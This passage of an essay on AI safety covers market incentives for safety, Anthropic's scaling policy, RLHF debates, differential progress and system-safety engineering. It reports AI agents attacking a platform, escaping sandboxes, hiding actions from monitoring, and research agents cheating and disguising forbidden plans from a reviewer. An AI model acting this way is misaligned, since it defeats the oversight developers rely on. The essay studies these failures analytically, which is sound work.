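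Invented numbers can illustrate the economic argument. Suppose a coding agent saves a company $20 whenever it completes a task and costs the company $500 in repairs whenever it fails. If it fails at a rate *p*, each task is worth on average 20 × (1 − *p*) − 500 × *p* dollars, or 20 − 520*p*. At a 10% failure rate, the company loses $32 per task and wouldn't want the agent even for free. It breaks even at just under 4%, and at 1% it gains $14.80 per task.

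A developer that can reduce the failure rate from 10% to 1% can therefore charge up to $14.80 for something that nobody would have taken before. This gives it a good reason to pay for the research, whether or not anyone at the company cares about safety, and customers get reliability as part of the product.

But the calculation includes only what failures cost the buyer. Suppose each failure also does $2,000 of damage to people whose records leak. At a 1% failure rate, the buyer still gains $14.80 per task, but the buyer and those people together lose $5.20. The agent does more good than harm only if the failure rate is below about 0.8%. The buyer has no financial reason to pay for the improvement from 1% to that level unless a court or regulator creates one.

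Deliberate attacks are a harder case for this view, because the customer may be the one who wants to do harm, and a thief also prefers a reliable agent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers aren't held back by the slow pace at which organisations adopt new technology. They propose making society more resilient, for example by using AI to find weaknesses in the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. They say this needs public investment, and that governments have so far done little.

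Rare disasters are also hard for a market to price. Suppose that one task in a million does $1 billion of damage. That averages $1,000 per task, far more than the agent is worth. But a company with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the risk costs its owners only $10 per task and they still come out $4.80 ahead. They probably won't have seen a disaster either, because there's a 90% chance that 100,000 tasks will pass without one.

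Lawsuits can't fully correct this, since a bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* therefore proposes that when a system causes a small accident that could easily have been much larger, courts should make its developer pay for the larger risk as well. Narayanan and Kapoor see part of the same problem, writing that it would be little consolation that a careless company will eventually go out of business if it might take civilisation down with it.

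Buyers must also be able to recognise a bad product. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how hard this can be. The health software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis. Internal tests suggested it was highly accurate, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. Hospitals had little chance of spotting this from an accuracy figure.

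Developers may even prefer not to know about a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that builds a powerful attack to test its own model may then have to admit that it is knowingly releasing something dangerous. Ramakrishnan writes in the Yale Journal on Regulation that fear of liability can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Liability, the usual remedy for harm to third parties, can thus make hidden failures harder to find.

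Competition can make this worse. If buyers can't judge safety, a firm that spends money on it falls behind one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such races in garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mining, and say they ended when regulation forced firms to bear the costs of their accidents. They are more optimistic about self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was about to close. They think safety helped cause these outcomes. But by their account, Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, a decision made by regulators rather than passengers.

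Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as their example of a market that failed. When a car hits somebody, people can usually tell which company built it, but nobody can easily trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 seems at first to support the optimists. The Russian news site The Insider reported that the company paused training of its newest models twice in three months. The first pause followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The second came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

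During the second pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is close to the process of testing and refinement that LeCun describes, and OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work to do it, despite fierce competition.

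But it is weak evidence that customers demanded safety. The September incident involved a research model, which no customer had bought. Such incidents often affected outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI may have acted partly as its own customer, since a laboratory can't make much use of agents that escape from its computers, and it also had its reputation and possible regulation to consider. In both cases, OpenAI paused only after something had gone wrong.

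Outsiders also found problems that no ordinary buyer could have seen. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found, among other flaws, a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the repairs.

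Anthropic's experience is better evidence about expensive precautions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out stricter safeguards for more capable models and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put them in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund summarise the company's main justification, which is that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

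Announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that government action had been slow, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund note that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures.

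The change was smaller than it sounds, because earlier versions already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that the change didn't lower any existing safeguard. In April, Anthropic made explicit in version 3.1 that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should (Anthropic 2026).

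Still, as one would expect in a race, Anthropic kept the precautions it could maintain on its own and turned many of the others into recommendations for everyone. Customer demand doesn't fully explain the precautions it kept, because several are meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, whose victims mostly wouldn't be customers. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. Conviction, reputation and the prospect of legislation probably mattered more here than sales.

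### An experiment on ten alignment failures

Customers can buy only what engineers know how to make. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could repair alignment failures by routine trial and error. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

The experiment covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), compliance with harmful requests and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, training it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor per attempt. They could see one another's results but not the test questions, and they weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger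 model.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks by the share of the remaining gap it closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model from 60% to 80% would close half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark results, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. Methods that caused a statistically clear drop in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following were also rejected.

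The repairs worked fairly well. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For almost every failure, they improved behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that places a model in adversarial conversations.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Still, the agents were cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each. Five agents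 working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the computers used for training.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 training examples. The improved version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and Sonnet 5 had been training it to score well on the same kind of audit.

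These results support LeCun, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor, on failures that people already know how to measure, but they are much weaker evidence about other failures. The result didn't generalise when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, so success depended on researchers having already built several good tests for the same problem. If a failure is unknown or very rare, the agents have nothing to optimise. Other failures may appear only after days of work, which would make each attempt to fix them slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. They didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

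A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Fixed tests make such tricks easier to catch than in research where success is a matter of judgement. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research of that kind could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a system is aligned.

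Engineering and customer pressure therefore tend to work best on the same failures, the frequent and visible ones that somebody can test for. Easy repairs don't do much about the rare or hidden failures that customers also miss. Even when a repair is available, customers may not want it, since some people presumably like a chatbot that agrees with them.

### Where this view parts from Russell's

Russell, LeCun, and Narayanan and Kapoor all doubt that developers can make a finished model safe with a final round of training, but they disagree about what to do instead. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep today's methods and build controls into the products and institutions around the models. Russell thinks the methods must be replaced, because controls around a system that nobody understands can't provide the guarantees he wants.

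LeCun is closer to Russell on this than his jet engine comparison suggests. He told TIME that large language models are an "off-ramp" on the road to intelligent machines, and according to the forum post, he agrees with many safety researchers that they can't be controlled. He wants to replace them with systems built so that they have to obey their guardrails. But he thinks today's models are too weak to be a serious threat, and he expects engineers to have time to improve their successors through trial and error. Russell wants proof of safety before anyone relies on the machine. By that standard, the automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' experiment only speed up the after-the-fact training he objects to.

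## The case for keeping safety research separate from capability research

Some people think researchers need to distinguish progress in safety from progress in AI, because AI will become more capable anyway and may not become safer as it does. People who expect safety to come from building AI well, whether by Russell's methods or by LeCun's trial and error, have little need for the distinction.

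*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes the argument in most detail. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of an event that permanently curtails humanity's potential.) Hendrycks and Mazeika say that a more capable system can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage if it goes wrong or if somebody uses it maliciously. A knowledgeable, quick-witted person isn't necessarily honest or kind, and they see no reason to assume that a capable machine will be. Greater capability therefore has a mixed effect on safety. Advancing capability is also "obviously not neglected", so a researcher who wants to prevent harm will usually achieve more by doing work that the rest of the field won't do by default.

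Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a reason why customers won't pay for enough safety. They count reliability in "nines". A success probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. The company in the earlier example gains $20 when its coding agent succeeds and loses $500 when it fails, so a second nine is worth about $47 per task, but a third is worth less than $5. With a catastrophe that can happen only once, however, each extra nine makes it ten times less likely, and if the risk is constant over time, civilisation lasts ten times longer on average. They conclude that further nines keep most of their value long after an ordinary customer would have stopped paying for them.

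They still want safety considered from the start. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development, and they warn that adding safety later costs more and is sometimes impossible. Russell would agree. Unlike him, though, they want some researchers to aim at safety and to check that their work hasn't merely made the system more capable.

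### Bostrom's order of invention

The idea goes back to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. He thought that nobody could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, vaccines and antiviral drugs should come before biological weapons.

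*Differential progress*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, says Bostrom offered differential technological development as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. The entry uses "differential progress" for the wider aim of speeding up whatever reduces risk and delaying whatever increases it. Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Differential technological development*, a post on the same forum, quotes a passage that recommends paying attention to how fast different technologies develop relative to one another.

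Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the principle to research within a single technology, but they leave out the half about slowing down. They assume other researchers will keep raising capability, and they want safety researchers to improve safety by more than that progress would improve it anyway.

It can be difficult to decide what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, points out that Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth speeding up included superintelligence, because it could help people deal with nanotechnology and other dangers. Few people who worry about AI would put it on that list now. Even a missile shield, which looks purely defensive, may make a country more willing to strike first. Nielsen finds the sorting fairly easy for existing products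 such as flame-retardant building materials, but much harder for the long-run effects of new technologies, which Bostrom introduced the concept of differential technological development to address. Nielsen wants independent people to keep re-examining each judgement, partly because funders increasingly rely on the distinction.

### Measuring the balance between safety and capability

Research often affects safety and capability together. Training a model on a large general dataset before it learns its specific task makes it more accurate and more robust. A better internal model of the world makes an agent more capable and may make it less likely to cause side effects. Some researchers treat truthfulness as a safety goal, but one way to make a model more truthful is to teach it more facts, which also makes it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capability gain from safety research a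 "capabilities externality". They advise truthfulness researchers to concentrate on honesty and calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). For example, a coding agent can learn to say that it is 60% sure of a repair without getting better at repairs.

They ask researchers to report how much a method improves a safety measure, such as accuracy on inputs chosen by an adversary. They also ask how much it changes a measure correlated with general capability, such as the score in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

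Suppose a base model scores 70 on capability and 40 on safety, and that across ordinary models each extra point of capability comes with one extra point of safety. A model's expected safety score is then 40 + (its capability score − 70).

| Invented model | Capability | Safety | Safety expected from the trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Base model with a new safety method | 70 | 50 | 40 | +10 |
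| More capable model | 80 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Deliberately weakened model | 60 | 40 | 30 | +10 |

The new safety method and the more capable model both reach a safety score of 50. Only the safety method improves the balance between safety and capability, since the more capable model is as safe as expected for its capability. Presenting that model's ten-point gain as an achievement of safety research would be what critics call safetywashing.

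Hendrycks and Mazeika give an example of safety improving with little change in capability. They plotted the ImageNet accuracy of various models against how well the models detected anomalies, meaning inputs unlike those they were trained on. More accurate ordinary models were generally better at this, but some methods improved detection without changing accuracy much.

They also speak of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but the phrase is misleading if taken literally. Dividing safety by capability gives 0.57 for the base model and 0.63 for the more capable one, so a model could improve its ratio just by following the trend. Distance from the trend is a better measure, but it gives the weakened model +10 even though that model's safety score hasn't changed. The gain may be real if a weaker model does less damage, but few customers would want such a model. This is a good reason to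 publish the safety and capability scores separately.

The test depends on a reliable trend, which requires scores from many models built without the safety method. If safety actually rises by half a point per point of capability, the more capable model scores 5 points above the trend, but if safety rises by one and a half points, the same model scores 5 points below it. A trend drawn from small models may also not hold for large ones.

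Even a correct trend doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Suppose the safety score is the percentage of dangerous situations that a model handles properly. The more capable model then fails in 50 cases out of 100 instead of 60. If each of its failures does twice as much damage as one of the less capable model's, total harm rises from 60 units to 100. Total harm falls only if damage per failure grows by less than 20%. This is why Hendrycks and Mazeika don't accept a higher safety score, on its own, as evidence of greater safety.

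Researchers more often check whether safety work lowers a model's capabilities than whether it raises them. For example, when Chen and colleagues had AI agents repair alignment failures, they rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in mathematics or general knowledge. Hendrycks and Mazeika would also want to know if those scores rose.

### Why the same paper warns against "safety vs. capabilities"

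The people who proposed this test also call a "safety vs. capabilities" framing counterproductive. They expect humanity to need capability eventually, and their only objections to working on it are that its effect on safety is uncertain and that plenty of people already do so. Their advice is about what safety researchers should work on now, and it doesn't imply that capability researchers are doing harm. They compare the arrangement they want to information security, whose specialists work with other software engineers rather than against them.

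The distinction is still likely to cause disagreement. An engineer who makes a model both safer and more useful will see the added usefulness as a success, while a cautious follower of Hendrycks and Mazeika would see it as a side effect to avoid.

Hendrycks and Mazeika answer several objections. Some researchers say they must build more capable systems to study their dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are already plenty of neglected problems to study, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the systems. Some organisations say they should build powerful AI first because they have the best motives. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can count on keeping a large lead, and think the money might reduce risk more if it went to safety research. They take more seriously the worry that safety work could create false confidence and lead companies to release models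 too early. But in 2022 they thought the more pressing problem was that many companies had no safety research team.

The advice to wait has become harder to assess as models have improved. If the most informative failures appear only in the most capable systems, safety researchers need access to those systems, which often means working for the companies that build them.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

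Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made chatbots pleasant to use, is the hardest case for the distinction between safety and capability research. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

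People working on alignment did much of the early development of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015, when most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and considered a version with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to go straight to feedback from real people. By 2019 a team started by his colleague Geoffrey Irving had applied the method to language models. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

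Before ChatGPT came out, Hendrycks and Mazeika had used this kind of training as an example of a capability externality. They argued that people prefer smarter models, so training a model on people's preferences for summaries, answers and code can amount to making it generally more capable. They suggested modelling more lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended RLHF work, arguing that it is difficult to make progress on harder alignment problems before somebody has implemented the basic solution. Researchers can see how a method fails only after they have built it, and few people will listen to warnings about the failures of a method that nobody has tried. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same technical parts as RLHF.

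He considered the harm small. He thought training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as human feedback, and that companies would have adopted human feedback once it mattered to their profits. He guessed, "wildly" by his own description, that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He also thought avoiding RLHF might have delayed progress only to make it more sudden later, when people realised how capable the models already were. And it seemed somewhat unwise to him to try to slow AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters turn against them.

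Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument took place, disagreed strongly. He saw RLHF as almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and that this had done as much for capability research as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success to the chat format, easier access and improvements in the underlying model. He also thought people had failed to notice how good such models had become, and he expected them to find out soon anyway.

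Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared figures. Habryka put total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated about eight to sixteen. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so by his figures RLHF brought advanced AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. These are guesses by two well-informed people, but both think that releasing ChatGPT brought advanced AI closer.

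Neither Christiano nor Habryka had a clean experiment to cite. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated answers and one with RLHF, and saw only modest differences, but others noted that the models might also have had different training data. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as one outside observer guessed, then RLHF might be what makes a chatbot sellable. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably trained Sydney badly, because earlier models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as much.

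One critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF was either useless or harmful, since it made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and sped up capability if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters a great deal, and that a harmful effect still has to be weighed against the good ones. This answers the dilemma, but it also weakens his appeal to what companies would have done anyway, because the same work gave both alignment research and commercial chatbots an earlier start.

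The two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend wouldn't settle the case either. RLHF may barely change a model's score on a test of knowledge or reasoning, which would make it look like the hypothetical safety method that kept capability at 70. But it makes the model far more useful to customers, whose money pays for the next model. Christiano himself says that RLHF affects the capabilities relevant to risk indirectly, by making systems more useful. Benchmarks run on a single model can't measure that effect.

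Later assessments have mostly been less optimistic about RLHF as a solution. A 2023 survey of the method found many open problems and some fundamental limitations, and recommended using it as one of several layers of protection. Christiano had already warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment. He wanted further work to focus on cases that commercial training handles badly, such as rare, very high-stakes failures and questions where human judges can't tell whether an answer is right. Some forum participants proposed a similar division of labour, in which companies develop the basic method because they need it for their products and safety researchers study the problems it leaves unsolved.

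### Critch's argument that no technical work is safe in itself

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has followed debates about existential risk for some 15 years, thinks both sides of the RLHF dispute can make the same mistake. In 2024 he argued that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who gets it and how they use it. An obedient AI system can help its user write the code for an unsafe one. Tools for understanding a model's internals also help its developers work faster, and a truthful system will give truthful answers to someone building something dangerous.

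Critch rejects the idea that research lies on a line with safety at one end and capability at the other. Advances in alignment nearly always bring powerful AI closer, he says, because companies immediately use them to improve their products and their own programming tools. But this isn't always bad, because if powerful AI arrives late, a huge stock of computers may be ready for it to use, and the change could be more abrupt. Critch was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public understand what was coming. He offers no simple rule for choosing research, but tells researchers to think through how people will use their results.

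David Krueger, who has written with Critch about existential safety, described a related problem in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. People have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful while still untrustworthy, and the pressure to deploy it becomes very strong. Krueger calls this the "ditch of danger". Companies may not buy a coding agent that fails 10% of the time, in which case it does no damage. If researchers reduce its failure rate to 1% and companies give it a million tasks, it fails 10,000 times and does more harm than the less reliable version did.

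Several readers defended technical work against Critch. One said that if an aligned system does terrible things because a bad person told it to, alignment succeeded and something else failed. Anyone who thinks machines with the wrong goals are much more dangerous than machines controlled by bad people should still expect research on obedience to help on balance. Another reader mocked the argument by saying that ball bearings aren't perfect spheres either, meaning that every category is an approximation and only needs to be a good one. A third suggested that published demonstrations of danger, such as removing the safeguards from an openly available model, are overwhelmingly positive. Someone replied that the benefit depends on publication, since a disreputable company could use the same work privately, which rather supports Critch.

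His argument refutes the belief that a field can guarantee good results, but it is weaker against Hendrycks and Mazeika, who claim only that some work improves the odds. They also regard safety as a property of a whole system of people, organisations and machines, and they include "systemic safety" among their four research areas. Yet both measurements they ask for concern the model, so a researcher could report them faithfully without considering who will use the method.

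One response is to include far more social science in the field, which could still remain separate from capability research. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reported on a workshop that brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability. Its co-organiser Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, said the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power.

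### Nielsen's later version

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) has since argued that much of the alignment work done in the name of differential progress speeds up dangerous capabilities without making the world any less vulnerable to them. He thinks the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would give people, for example to design a lethal virus, though a system might also escape control. Developers can train a model to refuse to help with such a task, but others can undo the training. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an openly released model far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic virus.

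The alternative Nielsen prefers resembles fire safety. In *Which Future?* (2026), he observes that people manage the danger of fire with better building materials, alarms and fire codes rather than by training matches to be safe. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on such measures by 2014. The comparison is useful for misuse, where someone uses a model as a tool, but weaker for loss of control, because a match doesn't plan. One reply to Nielsen is that AI systems working together could cut off people's basic needs using ordinary robots and infrastructure, without inventing any new weapon. Another is that a well-aligned superintelligence could foresee that an invention was dangerous and decline to develop it. Both replies give technical alignment an important role, though the second helps only if nearly all such systems are well aligned.

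### Who is responsible for the harm

A separate safety field may also give people who build more capable systems an excuse to say that preventing harm is somebody else's job. Hendrycks and Mazeika come close to inviting this when they suggest that capability researchers should increasingly focus on the potential benefits of AI while safety researchers focus on reducing the worst risks.

A separate safety field might entrench the habit of leaving risk to others, but that habit is older than the field. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said that computer science, like much of science and engineering, had a culture of always talking about benefits. He thought this helped explain why there had been so much AI research and so little technical thought about existential risk.

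Hendrycks and Mazeika partly answer this by listing safety culture, the attitude of a system's creators towards safety, among the main causes of safe or unsafe operation. They cite an engineer who considers it the most important thing to fix. That makes safety partly the job of the people who build the system, even when specialists do much of the research. Whether builders accept the job probably depends more on their employer than on whether safety is a separate field. Specialists who can delay a release are hard to ignore, but if they can only publish papers, their colleagues can much more easily leave safety to them.

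## The safety engineers' view that a reliable system can still be unsafe

Specialists in system safety, a branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and spacecraft, say that a system that fails less often is often no safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika count nines of reliability, and LeCun plans to refine AI through trial and error. Both approaches make most sense if fewer failures do make a system safer.

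The best-known writer among safety engineers is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) uses the usual engineering definition of reliability, the probability of meeting specified requirements, and defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". She also points out that nothing a system does can count as a failure if nobody has stated or assumed any requirements for it. This matters for a chatbot, since nobody has written down everything it should do.

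### A lost spacecraft and a stuck door

Leveson's main example of a reliable but unsafe design is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during its descent to Mars, the movement produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. But the software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so they wrote software that responded by shutting down the engines. The software shut them down during the descent, and the craft crashed.

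The legs and the software both met their specifications. More reliable legs or more carefully tested code wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was in how the two worked together. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident and says they become more common as designs become more complex.

One could object that the spacecraft as a whole was unreliable, since its job was to land. Leveson replies with the example of a chemical plant that produces its chemicals on schedule while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. The plant as a whole is reliable but unsafe. She distinguishes the plant's mission, making chemicals, from the constraints on how it may do so.

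Somebody could still add "release no toxins" to the plant's requirements and call a leaking plant unreliable. Russell does something similar when he defines good AI as AI that does what people want. Leveson keeps missions and constraints separate because, in practice, they often conflict. For example, the best protections against detonating a nuclear bomb by accident also make it less likely to detonate when intended. Combining both requirements into a single reliability score would hide how much of one the designers gave up for the other.

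The opposite case is a device that often fails but does no harm. Suppose a train's doors open only when a sensor signals that the train has stopped at a platform, and the sensor gives no signal at one stop in 50. The doors then stay shut until a guard opens them by hand, and the passengers are annoyed but unhurt. A replacement sensor that fails only once in 5,000 stops is 100 times as reliable, but it is much more dangerous if it fails by signalling that a moving train has stopped, because the doors can then open while the train is moving.

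Even the first sensor is safe only in the right setting. Leveson notes that train doors must stay shut when the train is away from a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. If the train catches fire in a tunnel, the normally harmless failure becomes deadly unless the designers provided another way out.

People can be unreliable and safe too. Leveson says operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring their instructions, while operators at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, contributed to its serious 1979 accident by following their training. An AI agent's strict obedience to its instructions could also contribute to an accident.

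### Where software accidents come from

In a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Leveson says she has seen hundreds of software-related accidents in 40 years, and that none came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Testing couldn't have caught flaws in the requirements, because it only checks whether software meets them. Formal verification has the same limit, as Russell and his co-authors acknowledged in their 2015 research priorities.

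Leveson's claim is hard to disprove, because after an accident an investigator can nearly always name a missing requirement that would have prevented it. But the claim is still useful because it directs engineers' attention to the requirements. Leveson concludes that safety requirements should be written not by software engineers but by system engineers, who consider the machine, its operators and its surroundings together. If she is also right about AI, the people who build models can't make them safe on their own, however good their methods are.

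Leveson's history of engineering also gives a less comforting precedent than LeCun's jet engines. High-pressure steam engines transformed industry in the early 19th century, but their boilers often exploded. Engineers added safety devices without success because they didn't understand how pressure built up or how boilers corroded, and wouldn't until after the middle of the century. Leveson adds that turning a discovery into a product once took about 30 years, but only two or three by the time she wrote. That leaves less time to learn from accidents, so she thinks engineers must put more effort into preventing the first one.

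### What critics ask AI researchers to change

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, has done much to apply Leveson's work to AI. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) criticises the approach of Amodei and colleagues for concentrating on the model and its objective. He wants developers to study the people and institutions around the model as well. One of his examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials using a system that classified people by risk wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe says a proper analysis would have included what a wrong accusation does to a family, and so required a way to appeal.

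Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes the same criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts. He thinks the report often uses "safety" to mean reliability. Facial recognition can become more accurate and still be unsafe, because a government may use it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation can be wrong without being unsafe, because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe therefore rejects safety claims based on the model alone. He suggests using simpler systems than general-purpose AI for many safety-critical jobs.

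*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares the categories of Amodei and colleagues with real accidents, including one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software didn't identify her, and the test driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterwards how drivers had behaved, but rarely did. US accident investigators named the driver's role as the probable cause, and traced several contributing failures to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Since everyone expected an experimental car to make mistakes, Raji and Dobbe think the more important failure was in the safeguards around it. They ask researchers to study how engineers actually work, check their theories against real cases, and give affected people a say in what counts as safe.

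Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security company Trail of Bits, argues most directly against the idea that safety means matching intentions. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she says that alignment is a kind of system requirement, because it concerns what stakeholders want the system to do. Safety engineers also ask what harm the system could cause while doing exactly that. She wants developers to define the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, as makers of self-driving cars do, and then assess the risks under those conditions. A company might specify, for example, that its coding agent may edit one project, using a copy of the database, while a programmer is on duty. Khlaaf thinks a risk assessment is intractable for a general-purpose model with no such limits, because it has too many possible uses.

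One method for doing this kind of analysis is System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed with John Thomas. Applied to the coding agent, it might go like this:

1. The company lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as a leak of customer records.
2. It maps who controls what and what feedback they get. The agent changes the database, a programmer approves the changes, and her manager sets how many she must approve in an hour.
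3. It asks how each action could be unsafe if somebody took it wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. The programmer might approve a change that exposes the records.
4. It works out how that could happen. Perhaps her screen shows only a summary, and her hourly target leaves no time to read more.

No test of the agent alone would reveal that the manager's target was dangerous.

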